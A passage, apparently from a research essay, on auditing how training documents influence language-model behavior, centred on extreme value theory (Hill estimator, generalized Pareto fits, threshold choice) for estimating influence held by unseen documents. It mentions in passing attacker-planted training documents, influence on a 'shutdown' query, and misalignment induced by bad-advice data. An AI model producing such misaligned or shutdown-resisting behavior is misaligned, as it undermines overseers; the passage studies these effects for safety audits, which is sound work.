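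Influence on SocialIQA was distributed across the training data differently from influence on the other three tests. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), a later account of the study, reports that SocialIQA's regional averages correlated with those of the other three tests at 0.22 at most, while those three correlated with each other at 0.76 or more. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), published by Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, describes the important regions for SocialIQA as narrative and interpersonal writing, including literature, customer support and question-and-answer threads.

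One region, documents that combined the topic of literature with the format of customer support, had an average influence on SocialIQA 16 standard deviations above the mean for all 576 regions. A single value that far from the mean accounts for about 44 percent of the total variance across the regions.

A region's high average doesn't establish that influence is strongly concentrated, because most of its documents could be fairly influential or a handful could be enormously so. An auditor trying to fit the tail of the influence distribution needs to distinguish these cases, but the team has chosen not to release scores for individual documents. A high average also doesn't mean that a region holds much of the total influence, because the largest region has more than 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest.

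The researchers tested the regional averages by making the model unlearn either influential regions within a topic or random documents from the same topic. Unlearning the influential regions lowered the SocialIQA score by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random documents. On the two knowledge tests, the extra drop was about 0.2 points, with confidence intervals that included zero. On science reasoning, unlearning the random documents lowered the score slightly more. The regional averages therefore identify text that matters for social reasoning, but the effect is modest.

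### Image generators: removing an image or an artist

The strongest evidence that influence is spread out comes from image generators. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. For each generated image, they looked for the single piece of training data whose removal would change the image most, keeping the starting noise the same. The size of that change is the image's counterfactual radius. If the radius is small, no one piece of training data was responsible for the image.

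Each generator in the study averaged the outputs of several smaller ones, trained on different subsets of the data. Switching off every component that had seen a training image removed that image without retraining. Twenty components were enough for the largest dataset in the study, because each image was used to train a different set of ten, and there are 184,756 possible sets.

They trained 24 of these generators on between 256 and 162,770 images and found that the average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. This power law describes how the radius changes with training set size, not how influence is distributed across images, so it gives no tail index. Training set size explained 85 percent of the variation when they compared images pixel by pixel, and 59 percent when they compared content.

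Removing all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist produced the same result. For a generator trained on 1,336 artworks, the training image closest to one output was a painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's works changed the output substantially. For a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to one output was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left the output largely unchanged. Searching for influential documents by similarity can therefore mislead auditors, because the most similar item may have made little difference.

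To check whether switching off components had created the pattern, Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch, 1,280 of them with one image missing. The radius was again smaller with 1,024 training images than with 256. They also tested whether one image matters less in a large dataset only because it is a smaller fraction of the data. When they divided the data into 96 groups and removed a whole group at a time, the radius still fell as the dataset grew. They think this happens because other images in a large dataset teach the same features as the missing ones. If that is right, language models should show the same pattern, although the study didn't test any.

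In a test with black-and-white digits, only 14 of 3,731 generated images were completely unattributable, meaning they stayed exactly the same whichever training image was missing. More importantly for an audit, the main results are averages over 25 to 100 outputs per generator, which would almost certainly miss a rare output that depends heavily on one image. Dai and Gifford point to earlier research that found such outputs in image generators trained on about a billion images, which produced near-copies of training images roughly once in a million outputs.

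### Different models, different documents

Two models can learn the same behavior from the same data and still depend on different documents. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between influence scores from different runs of the same model. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad automotive advice, and some were negative for career and educational advice. When OLMo was retrained, removing examples chosen by another model's scores usually changed its misalignment rate less than removing examples chosen by its own. Models from the same family didn't clearly agree more than models from different families.

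Ruis and colleagues found even less agreement in pretraining data. Across 36 prompts given to both models, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium that both models answered in the same words. They take this as a sign that the larger model relies on very different data. Noise could also explain part of this, since most of the 5 million documents are irrelevant to any given question, and random errors in their scores would hide any agreement about the few relevant ones.

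None of this shows whether the shape of the tail differs between models. Two models could have the same tail index but entirely different top documents. An auditor might therefore be able to use a smaller model to estimate roughly how heavy a larger model's tail is, even if the smaller model's list of top documents is useless for the larger one, but so far this is only a possibility.

### Which behaviors look concentrated

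Recalling a specific fact or reproducing a specific image seems to depend most on individual documents. Simple arithmetic and ordinary image generation depend on them much less, because so much of the training data teaches the same thing. Influence is probably concentrated when few documents contain the relevant material. If so, a risky behavior that almost nobody writes about is a better candidate for concentrated influence than one that appears throughout fiction and online arguments. An attacker's planted documents are also an obvious candidate, although they usually influence the model as a group.

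This is only a rough guide. Grosse and colleagues had two queries about paperclips, and only the longer one had an infinite standard deviation. On the density reading, the longer query had a tail index of 1.1, so its unseen-size share would be over half, while the shorter query had an index above 2, so its share would be less than a twentieth. If the tail can differ that much between two queries on the same subject, an auditor would need to estimate the index for each behavior, preferably using several versions of the query, rather than assume it from the type of behavior.

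## Fitting the tail: extreme value theory and the tail index

To estimate the tail index for a behavior, an auditor has to infer from the most influential documents in the sample how common even more influential ones are. Insurers have the same problem when they price cover for claims larger than any they have paid. They use extreme value theory, which rests on two theorems about the distribution of the largest values.

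### The two theorems

One theorem is about the maximum. Let M be the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution. M tends to grow with n, so we subtract some number b and divide by some number a, both depending on n, to keep it on a fixed scale. If the distribution of the result settles down to a limit other than a single fixed value, then, apart from a choice of units, the limit must be

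P((M − b)/a ≤ x) → exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ))

Only the shape ξ (the Greek letter xi) can differ. If ξ is positive, the limit is a Fréchet distribution and the original distribution has a heavy tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution, which is the limit for normal, exponential and log-normal distributions. If ξ is negative, the limit is a Weibull distribution and the original quantity has an upper bound.

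The other theorem is about everything above a high threshold u, which is more useful here because a sample has only one maximum but can have hundreds of exceedances. Under the same conditions, the amount by which an exceedance passes the threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ depends on the threshold, but ξ is the same as in the theorem about maxima. Drees (2018), in *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks*, notes that each limit holds exactly when the other does. When the tail is heavy, ξ = 1/α, where α is the tail index. If σ also equals ξu, the formula simplifies to (x/u)^(−α), the ordinary Pareto distribution.

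Extrapolation works because raising the threshold doesn't change the shape of the tail. With a Pareto tail and α = 1.5, about 1 in 32 of the documents above the threshold u are also above 10u, and about 1 in 32 of those are above 100u. The auditor can measure the first fraction in the sample and assume the second, since the sample has very few documents above 100u.

This requires the ratio P(X > tx)/P(X > t) to approach x^(−α) as t grows. Drees says that almost all the textbook distributions for insurance claims meet the general condition for a limit to exist. The draws must also be independent and come from one distribution, which random sampling mostly ensures. The threshold must be high enough for the approximation to be good, but the theorems don't specify how high.

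Influence also has an upper limit. No document can raise a response's probability above 1, so if the response would have a log-probability of −30 without the document, the document's influence can't exceed 30. A power law (ξ > 0) can therefore hold only over some range of influence. The auditor has to assume that this range extends well past the documents in the sample, which seems reasonable given how few measured influences are even above 0.1.

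Researchers already use this kind of extrapolation on language models, though for queries rather than training documents. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a limited set of test queries to forecast a model's worst behavior across the far larger number it receives in deployment. It assumes a Gumbel tail, and its forecasts were often accurate. A heavy tail is harder to extrapolate because the unseen values can be much larger than the observed ones.

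### From a list of scores to an estimate

The basic procedure is short:

1. Score a random sample of documents, using scores that estimate amounts of influence rather than only ranks.
2. Sort the scores from largest to smallest.
3. Choose a threshold u. Usually this is the (k+1)th-largest score, which leaves k exceedances.
4. Fit a tail model to the exceedances.
5. Repeat with other thresholds.
6. Report the estimates for the whole range of thresholds, with their margins of error and the results of any tests of fit.

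An auditor can also test how well the fit predicts scores that weren't used to make it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30 percent of its queries to forecast the risk on the other 70 percent. A harder test would be to fit the tail to a random 25,000 of the 5 million scores and predict the largest scores among the rest. The full sample is 200 times as large as this subsample, the same ratio as the corpus to the sample. A bad prediction would be a clear warning against trusting the fit, but a good one would be weaker evidence for it, since the tail could still change shape beyond the largest sampled scores.

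### The Hill estimator

The simplest way to fit the tail is to assume that it is exactly Pareto above u and find the α that makes the observed exceedances most probable. The density of an exceedance x is then (α/u)·(x/u)^(−α−1). Taking logarithms and adding up over the k exceedances gives the log-likelihood:

ℓ(α) = k ln α − (α + 1) Σ ln(x/u) − k ln u

At the maximum the derivative is zero, so k/α = Σ ln(x/u), and

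α̂ = k / Σ ln(x/u)

This is the Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill proposed in 1975. Under a Pareto tail, ln(X/u) has an average of 1/α, so the estimator is the reciprocal of the sample average. The second derivative of ℓ is −k/α², which gives a standard error of about α/√k.

Suppose the eleventh-highest score in a sample is 0.010. We take that as the threshold, which leaves ten exceedances (the numbers are invented):

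| Influence x | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(x/u) | 0.095 | 0.182 | 0.262 | 0.336 | 0.531 | 0.693 | 0.875 | 1.163 | 1.548 | 2.398 |

The logarithms add up to 8.08, so α̂ = 10/8.08 = 1.24, with a standard error of 1.24/√10 = 0.39. Boucheron and Thomas (2015) point out in *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity* that the sum follows a gamma distribution when the tail is exactly Pareto, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.59 to 2.11. With only ten exceedances, the auditor therefore can't tell whether the mean is infinite or the variance is finite. If the sample had missed the most influential document, the estimate would have been 1.58.

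With 500 exceedances, the standard error falls to about 4.5 percent of α. This accounts only for random sampling variation and assumes that the tail is Pareto above the threshold.

Papers on these methods don't all estimate the same quantity. Németh and Zempléni (2018), in *Regression estimator for the tail index*, use "tail index" for ξ, which is 1/α, so a larger index means a heavier tail. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, the preprint of their 2009 paper, estimate the density exponent, α + 1, so their version of the Hill formula has an extra 1.

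### The generalized Pareto fit

The alternative is to estimate ξ and σ together by searching numerically for the most likely pair. For the ten documents above, the best fit has ξ at about 0.55 and σ at about 0.0103, which gives a tail index of 1.8, compared with 1.24 from the Hill estimator. The two results are compatible because ten documents are too few to estimate two parameters precisely. Drees gives the standard error of ξ for this fit as roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.49 here. The range within two standard errors of 0.55 includes everything from a bounded tail to a tail with an infinite mean.

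The Hill estimator's standard error for ξ is only ξ/√k. At a tail index of 1.5, the generalized Pareto fit would need about six times as many exceedances to be as precise.

Unlike the Hill estimator, the generalized Pareto fit doesn't assume that the tail is heavy or depend on where zero is. Adding 0.01 to every score in the example, and to the threshold, would leave the generalized Pareto fit unchanged but raise the Hill estimate from 1.24 to 1.89. An auditor wouldn't normally shift the scores on purpose, because zero influence has a definite meaning, but a small constant error in the scoring method would have the same effect. Drees also shows that the generalized Pareto fit can sometimes use a much lower threshold before bias sets in, so the extra exceedances may make up for its lower precision.

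Unfortunately, Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, found in simulations that its performance degrades when ξ is 0.5 or more. They add that such tails rarely arise in applications, but ξ of 0.5 or more means a tail index of 2 or less, which is the range that should worry an auditor and where the method is most needed. I would therefore expect to rely mainly on the Hill estimator, with the generalized Pareto fit as a check. A large disagreement between them would suggest that the threshold is too low or the scores have an offset.

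### Where to put the threshold

Every estimate so far is for a given threshold. A threshold that is too high leaves few exceedances and makes the estimate noisy, while one that is too low biases the estimate by including ordinary documents that don't follow the tail's pattern.

Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 methods for choosing a threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. When they applied most of them to the same 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, the estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.51, which correspond to tail indices from about 14 down to just under 2. They point out that most distributions change gradually from the bulk to the tail, so there is no "correct threshold" to find. They still suggest a minimum of about 20 exceedances.

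How fast the bias fades depends on how quickly the tail becomes a pure power law. A common way to describe this, known as a second-order condition, is

P(X > x) = C·x^(−α)·(1 + D·x^(−α|ρ|) + smaller terms)

The larger |ρ| is, the sooner the correction disappears. The best number of exceedances, k, grows in proportion to n^(2|ρ|/(1+2|ρ|)), where n is the sample size. For 5 million documents, that power of n is about 29,000 if |ρ| is 1 but only about 170 if |ρ| is 0.25, though the best k also depends on C and D. An auditor who doesn't know ρ could therefore be wrong about the best k by a factor of a hundred or more. Belzile and Davison warn that estimates of ρ are typically far too noisy to be useful.

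The traditional approach is to draw a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every k, and look for a stretch where the curve levels off. Plotting against the logarithm of k makes the important part easier to see. But the curve is often so jagged that the choice of k is "unavoidably subjective", as *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) puts it.

Bootstrap methods try to automate the choice of k by resampling the data. Németh and Zempléni describe a double bootstrap that uses the fact that, under a Pareto tail, the average of ln(x/u)² is twice the square of the average of ln(x/u). The difference between the two should be zero for any α, so the method can measure error without knowing α. With 5 million scores, an auditor might draw many resamples of 500,000 and find the k that brings this difference closest to zero on average, then repeat this with resamples of 50,000. If the best k were 2,000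 for the larger resamples and 500 for the smaller, it would have grown fourfold for a tenfold increase in data. The same growth from 500,000 to 5 million scores would suggest a k of 8,000 for the full sample, which a correction factor lowers to about 5,500.

Adaptive methods instead start at the top of the list, add exceedances one at a time, and stop when the new estimate differs from an earlier one by more than chance would explain. Boucheron and Thomas proved that a simple rule of this kind does about as well as any method can without knowing ρ. Carpentier and Kim had shown earlier that not knowing ρ unavoidably increases the error by a factor that grows with ln ln n. For 5 million documents and |ρ| = 1, the factor is about 1.4, ignoring constants.

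That drawback is tolerable, but the guarantee's assumption that the bias shrinks at some minimum rate is more worrying. Boucheron and Thomas note that, however k grows with the sample size, the bias disappears arbitrarily slowly for some heavy-tailed distribution.

Some popular methods also perform badly on very heavy tails. Németh and Zempléni tested one that picks the k whose fitted curve stays closest to the largest observed values. When the true ξ was 1, the estimates averaged about 0.85, so a tail index of 1 would be estimated as roughly 1.17. The bias was just as large with 10,000 observations as with 500. An auditor using this method would tend to underestimate the influence of unseen documents.

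### Tails that mislead the estimator

A clear plateau in a Hill plot can give the wrong tail index. In *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, Weron simulated 10,000 draws from a distribution with a tail index of 1.8. The plot leveled off at about 2.85 between 200 and 400 exceedances, and only came close to 1.8 with fewer than 50. When the true index was 1.95, the plateau was at 4.4 to 4.6, and no number of exceedances gave the right value. In both cases the plateau implied finite variance when the true variance was infinite, an error that would lead auditors to underestimate the risk from rare documents.

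The error can also go the other way. Statisticians have a standard bad example, which *Distribution sensitive estimators of the index of regular variation* (2020) calls the "Hill-horror" distribution. The value that a fraction q of draws exceeds is

x = q^(−1/α)·ln(1/q)

Without the logarithm this would be an exact Pareto distribution. The logarithm changes so slowly that, over any range an auditor could observe, it looks like part of the power law. The table shows roughly what the Hill estimator would give for a sample of 5 million, calculated from the formulas rather than simulated. It includes a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 3, which has no finite tail index.

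| True distribution | 50 exceedances | 500 exceedances | 50,000 exceedances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Hill-horror, α = 1.5 | 1.34 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| Log-normal | 1.56 | 1.39 | 0.98 |

With 500 exceedances from the Hill-horror distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 1.19 to 1.42, which excludes the true value. More data barely helps, since scoring all billion documents and fitting the top 500 would raise the estimate only to about 1.37.

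The drift from right to left in the table is a useful warning sign, but it can be hard to see. Between 500 and 50 exceedances, the Hill-horror estimate changes by 0.03, while its standard error at 50 is about 0.19. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (2009) found that a slowly changing factor like this can also produce misleading results in another common diagnostic, a plot of the average excess over each threshold.

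### Is it really a power law?

A goodness-of-fit test can reject a power law, but passing the test is only weak evidence for one. When Clauset and colleagues simulated samples of 100 or fewer observations from log-normal and exponential distributions, their test on average failed to reject a power law for either. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) argues more generally that such tests are informative only when they reject.

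Even 500 exceedances may not be enough to distinguish a power law from a log-normal. Under a power law, the standard deviation of ln(x/u) equals its mean, so their ratio is 1. For the top 500 of 5 million draws from a log-normal, the ratio would be about 0.95, with a sampling error of about 0.045. That is only about one standard error from a power law, and a test would usually miss the difference. With the top 5,000, the gap would be about four standard errors, but with a threshold that low, the test might reject a power law that does hold at higher values. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) describes a test based on this ratio, which is the most powerful unbiased test for choosing between a power law and a log-normal tail.

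A more general method is to compare the two fitted models directly. For each exceedance, take the logarithm of its density under the power law and subtract the logarithm of its density under the alternative, then add up the differences:

R = Σ [ln p(x) − ln q(x)]

A positive R favors the power law. Dividing R by √k times the standard deviation of the individual differences tests whether the sign could be chance. A result between about −2 and 2 means the data don't clearly favor either model.

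The comparison needs adjusting when one model contains the other. A truncated power law multiplies the density by e^(−λx), which makes very large values rarer, and setting λ to zero gives back the ordinary power law. The truncated version therefore always fits at least as well. Because an extra parameter can improve the fit by chance, a common rule is to require a log-likelihood gain of about 1.9 before preferring the truncated version. This alternative is particularly relevant in an audit because influence has an upper limit. A log-normal cut off at the threshold also contains the power law as a limiting case, so strictly speaking the data can never rule out every log-normal.

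Proposed power laws sometimes fail when tested. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 datasets that other researchers had suggested follow power laws, and ruled out a power law for some of them. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, examined a theory that researchers can judge how well a neural network is trained by fitting power laws to the eigenvalues computed from each layer's weights. They found that a power law typically fits those eigenvalues poorly.

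Clauset and colleagues warn that two models that fit equally well can give enormously different answers far into the tail. For the log-normal in the table, an auditor who fitted a Pareto tail to the top 500 would calculate an unseen-size share of about 17 percent, when the true share is about 8 percent. An auditor who can't reject either model should report both answers.

### Near-duplicate documents

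Web pages get copied, so a corpus may contain hundreds of slightly different versions of one influential document. A random sample of 1 in 200 documents will rarely include two versions from a group of 20, but it will include about five from a group of 1,000. Those five have similar scores, so together they provide little more information about the tail than one of them would.

Duplicates can change a small fit substantially. In the worked example, two more copies of the document with an influence of 0.110 would have lowered the Hill estimate from 1.24 to 0.93. In a larger sample, duplicates mainly make the estimate look more precise than it is. If 500 exceedances came in groups of five, they would carry roughly as much information as 100 independent ones, and the standard error would be 10 percent of α instead of 4.5 percent. In Drees's simulations on time series, confidence intervals that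 ignored dependence contained the true value much less often than they should have.

*Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (2019) found that tests that assume independent data reject too often when the data are dependent. Near-duplicates could therefore make an auditor reject a correct power law.

Hydrologists deal with a similar problem, because one storm can cause several days of extreme rain. They traditionally keep only the highest value from each cluster. An auditor could likewise group near-duplicates, keep one document from each group and fit the tail to those. Every copy in the corpus still counts toward the total, so the auditor would also need to record the group sizes and look for further copies of the top documents outside the sample.

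### Combining queries

Exceedances are scarce, but pooling them across queries works poorly if the queries have different tail indices, as the ones in Grosse and colleagues' study appear to. Suppose two queries have indices of 1.1 and 2.5, and the auditor divides each query's scores by its own threshold and pools equal numbers of exceedances. The Hill estimator would average the two values of 1/α and give an index of about 1.53, which is wrong for both queries. The pooled tail also isn't a power law. Among values more than ten times the threshold, 96 percent would come from the heavier-tailed query, so the estimate would move toward 1.1 as the threshold rose.

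Pooling makes more sense for paraphrases of the same query, which might plausibly share an index. The auditor should first estimate the index separately for each paraphrase, to see whether the estimates agree. Pooling will also improve precision less than it would with independent estimates, because the same documents will tend to top every list. Ten independent estimates would reduce the standard error by about two-thirds, but ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 with one another would reduce it by only about a quarter.

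A compromise is to estimate each index separately and then pull the noisier estimates toward the group average. Belzile and Davison suggest that analysts with many related datasets could borrow strength between them in a similar way, though they present this as a possibility, not an established method. But the behavior with the heaviest tail matters most in an audit, and pulling its estimate toward the average would make it look safer than it is.

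## From the fitted tail to the influence not yet found

The tail fit gives an auditor the threshold u, the number of exceedances k, and the tail index α. With these and the sizes of the sample and the corpus, the auditor can estimate how many influential documents the corpus contains, how influential the most influential one is, and their combined influence.

The formulas are mostly standard, but the example used throughout this section is invented. In it, an auditor has scored n = 5 million documents from a corpus of N = 1 billion, and k = 500 of the scored documents have an influence above u = 0.0005. The tail indices are the exponents that Grosse and colleagues published, under both possible readings.

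### How many documents, and how influential

Since 500 of the 5 million scored documents exceeded the threshold, the whole corpus should contain about 100,000 that do. With a Pareto tail, a fraction (x/u)^(−α) of those also exceed any higher level x, so

expected number above x = N·(k/n)·(x/u)^(−α)

An influence of 1 is 2,000 times the threshold. The expected number of documents in the corpus above this level is about 23 if α is 1.1, 0.7 if α is 1.57, and 0.01 if α is 2.1. If the expected number is m, the chance of at least one such document is about 1 − e^(−m), which is near certainty in the first case, 48 percent in the second, and 1 percent in the third. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses much the same reasoning to forecast whether any query in a large unseen set will exceed a given level of risk.

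Finding no such document in the sample is weak evidence that the corpus has none. At α = 1.1, a sample of 5 million would contain 0.12 of them on average, so 89 percent of samples would contain none. None of the passages in the eight scans that Grosse and colleagues plotted had an influence above 1, but that alone would be compatible with a couple of dozen such passages in a corpus of a billion.

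To estimate the largest influence, we can use a shortcut that Newman describes, and find the level that one document exceeds on average. Setting the expected number to 1 and solving for x gives

largest in the sample ≈ u·k^(1/α)

largest in the corpus ≈ u·(k·N/n)^(1/α)

The second level is (N/n)^(1/α) times the first. For a corpus 200 times as large as the sample, this factor is about 124 at α = 1.1 and 12 at α = 2.1.

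| Tail index α | Largest in sample | Largest in corpus | Corpus documents above 1 | Total influence above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.14 | 17.6 | 23 | 550 |
| 1.28 | 0.064 | 4.0 | 6 | 229 |
| 1.57 | 0.026 | 0.77 | 0.7 | 138 |
| 2.1 | 0.0096 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 95 |
| 2.57 | 0.0056 | 0.044 | 0.0003 | 82 |

The median and average sizes of the largest document both differ from these levels. At α = 1.1, the median is about 1.4 times the level in the table, and the average is more than ten times that level, because an occasional corpus would contain an enormous document.

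The best evidence on how well such extrapolation works comes from queries rather than documents. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. It fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores, after a transformation that suits a Gumbel tail. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. A log-normal distribution fitted to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time, which is a good reason to fit only the tail. But an error of a factor of ten is large for an auditor, because it can separate a document that barely affects a response from one that makes it several times as likely.

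### Total influence above the threshold

The average influence of documents above the threshold is αu/(α − 1), by the same integral that gave the formula for top shares. Multiplying by the expected number of these documents gives the tail influence of the corpus:

tail influence = N·(k/n)·αu/(α − 1)

At α = 1.1, the average exceedance is 11 times the threshold, so 100,000 documents hold a total of 550. At α = 2.1, the average is 1.9 times the threshold and the total is 95.

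An auditor who wants the total positive influence T can add the documents below the threshold, which are common enough for the sample to represent them well:

T ≈ (N/n)·[k·αu/(α − 1) + sum of positive influences in the sample up to u]

Dividing this by N gives an estimator of the mean that Liang Peng proposed in 2001 for tail indices between 1 and 2. *A Bias-reduced Estimator for the Mean of a Heavy-tailed Distribution* (Brahimi, Meraghni and colleagues, 2012) gives a formula for the estimator's error, which grows very quickly as α approaches 1. In the example, the standard error would be about 10 percent of the tail influence at α = 1.5 and 45 percent at α = 1.1.

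That formula assumes the tail is close enough to a power law above u. In simulations by Brahimi and colleagues with α = 1.5 and samples of 500, Peng's estimates averaged about 26 percent above the true mean. A version that corrects for bias in the fitted tail was still about 15 percent too high. An audit would have far more data, but 500 exceedances is still not a large number.

### The unseen-size share

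The next step is to find how much of the tail influence belongs to documents larger than any the sample could be expected to contain. Call the expected largest influence in the sample h, so h = u·k^(1/α). The expected number of corpus documents above h is N/n, or 200. Because a Pareto tail has the same shape above any threshold, their average influence is αh/(α − 1), and together they hold

(N/n)·αh/(α − 1)

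Dividing by the tail influence leaves h/(k·u). Substituting for h gives

unseen-size share = k^(1/α)/k = k^(−(α−1)/α)

With k = 500, this gives the shares calculated earlier for Grosse and colleagues' queries, which fall from 57 percent at α = 1.1 to 10 percent at α = 1.57. If the published exponents are themselves the tail indices, the shares are only 2 to 4 percent. Whether the auditor should worry about these queries therefore depends entirely on which convention the exponents follow.

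Corpus size and sample size both cancel. A corpus ten times as large would have ten times as many documents of unseen size and ten times as much tail influence. Scoring more documents helps only by raising k, and at α = 1.1 it helps very slowly.

The share also depends on the auditor's threshold. At α = 1.1, it would be 70 percent with 50 exceedances and 46 percent with 5,000, even if the tail followed the same power law throughout. A lower threshold adds documents of ordinary size to the tail, so the same 200 documents hold a smaller share of it. The amount they hold doesn't depend on the threshold. In the example, it is about 313 at α = 1.1 and 3.7 at α = 2.1. An auditor should report this amount along with the share, because shares are comparable only if they use the same k.

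Both figures are shares of the influence held by documents above the threshold, not of all positive influence, T. If those documents held a tenth of T, an unseen-size share of 57 percent would be 5.7 percent of T.

Taleb calculates a slightly different quantity, the share above the largest value actually in a sample. For the 500 exceedances, Taleb's formula multiplies the unseen-size share by Γ(2 − 1/α), where Γ is the gamma function. This lowers the share from 57 percent to 54 percent, which is an average over samples. In 90 percent of samples, the share would be between 43 and 63 percent. So if the auditor knew that α was 1.1, the share would not depend very much on which documents they happened to score.

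### What happens when α is uncertain

The auditor has to estimate α. With 500 exceedances, the estimate's standard error is about 4.5 percent, so an estimate of 1.1 has a 95 percent interval from just over 1.00 to about 1.20. As α increases across that interval, the unseen-size share falls from 98 to 36 percent, and the tail influence falls from about 14,000 to 300. The same relative error matters much less for a lighter tail. At α = 2.1, the share would be between 3 and 5 percent.

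Uncertainty about α also raises the expected share. Suppose α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8. The share is 35 percent at 1.2 and 6 percent at 1.8, so the auditor should expect 21 percent. The formula gives only 13 percent at the average α, 1.5. The expected share is higher because lowering α by 0.3 adds much more to the share than raising it by 0.3 takes away. The share is a convex function of α, which Taleb and Douady prove for top shares in general.

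Uncertainty about the convention has the same effect. An auditor who thinks the shutdown exponent of 2.28 is equally likely to be a density exponent (α = 1.28) or a tail index (α = 2.28) should expect a share of about 14 percent. Averaging the two indices before calculating the share would give 7 percent. The evidence favors the density reading, so the expected share should be higher than 14 percent.

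Taleb and Douady recommend using an index near the low end of the plausible range or, more rigorously, averaging the share over all the plausible values. The low end is a reasonable choice for a safety audit, where underestimating the share is usually worse than overestimating it. But averaging can fail when the estimate of α is near 1. If the estimate is 1.1 with a standard error of 0.05, about 2 percent of the probability lies below 1, where the expected tail influence is infinite, and this makes the average total infinite too.

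### Why influence needs a cap

The total is infinite only because the Pareto formula puts no upper limit on a document's influence. At α = 1.1, the expected number of documents in the corpus with an influence above 17.6 is one. Documents above that level would have an average influence of 193 and contribute 35 percent of all the tail influence. Most of that average comes from influence values so large that a corpus of a billion documents would almost never contain them.

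The behavior measure also limits how large an influence can be, because no document can raise a response's probability above 1. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, discuss many other quantities with upper limits, including insurance claims, floods and deaths in war. These limits make their means finite, but the data can look as though they come from a distribution with an infinite mean because the limits are so far above anything observed. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) gives the example of pandemics, which cannot kill more people than are alive.

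A simple remedy is to ignore influence above some cap H. The unseen-size share then becomes

(h^(1−α) − H^(1−α)) / (u^(1−α) − H^(1−α))

The numerator is proportional to the influence between h and H, and the denominator is proportional to the influence between u and H. One natural choice for H is the largest influence expected in a corpus of this size. At α = 1.1, this gives H = 17.6, and the share falls from 57 to 33 percent.

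| Tail index α | Share without cap | 95% interval | Share with cap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 57% | 36–98% | 33% | 25–46% |
| 1.28 | 26% | 17–41% | 19% | 14–27% |
| 1.57 | 10% | 8–15% | 9% | 7–13% |
| 2.1 | 4% | 3–5% | 4% | 3–5% |
| 2.57 | 2% | 2–3% | 2% | 2–3% |

The intervals use a cap recalculated for each value of α. For heavy tails, the cap makes the interval lower and much narrower. The capped share also remains finite and sensible when α is 1 or less. At exactly 1, the formula needs logarithms instead of powers and gives 46 percent. For light tails, the cap makes almost no difference because the uncapped formula puts so little influence at extreme sizes.

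An auditor could also impose the cap by counting each document above H as having an influence of exactly H, instead of discarding it. Taleb and Cirillo prefer a smooth transformation that increasingly compresses large values as they approach H, which avoids an abrupt cutoff in the distribution. At α = 1.1, these two methods would give about 37 and 35 percent, so the choice of method matters much less than the cap itself.

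But a document can exceed a cap based on the size of the corpus. The cap is set so that one document exceeds it on average, which means there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does. At α = 1.1, there is an 8 percent chance of a document more than ten times as influential as the cap, if the power law continues that far. The capped share is closer to what a typical corpus would contain, while the uncapped share gives full weight to rare corpora with an extremely influential document. An auditor mainly concerned with these rare cases shouldn't rely on the capped share alone.

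The power law may also stop well before this cap. An influence of 17.6 would multiply a response's probability by more than 40 million, which is very hard to believe of one ordinary document among a billion. If the auditor had good reason to think no single document could have an influence above 1, the share at α = 1.1 would fall to 19 percent. The training process might impose such a limit, because developers usually restrict how far a single update can change the model. But deriving a limit on influence from that restriction would take careful work, since later training can amplify a small change.

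The scores alone are unlikely to show whether the tail has a cutoff. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015), in *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions*, provide a formal test for one and point out that it matters most when extrapolating beyond the sample. Such a test can detect a cutoff near the largest scores, but if the largest score is 0.14 and the cutoff is at 5, the sample will look almost exactly like one from a tail with no cutoff. The auditor therefore has to justify the choice of cutoff with knowledge about the model, and should show how the answer changes with different cutoffs.

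### Why not read the share off the sample?

Measuring how concentrated influence is among the scored documents would be simpler than using the tail model, but it can underestimate the unseen-size share. That share is the portion of influence held by the top 1 in 500 documents in the tail. Since the auditor has 500 exceedances, the obvious estimate is the share held by the largest one. At α = 1.1, a rough calculation puts this estimate at about 14 percent in a typical sample, while the true figure is 57 percent, or 33 percent with the cap.

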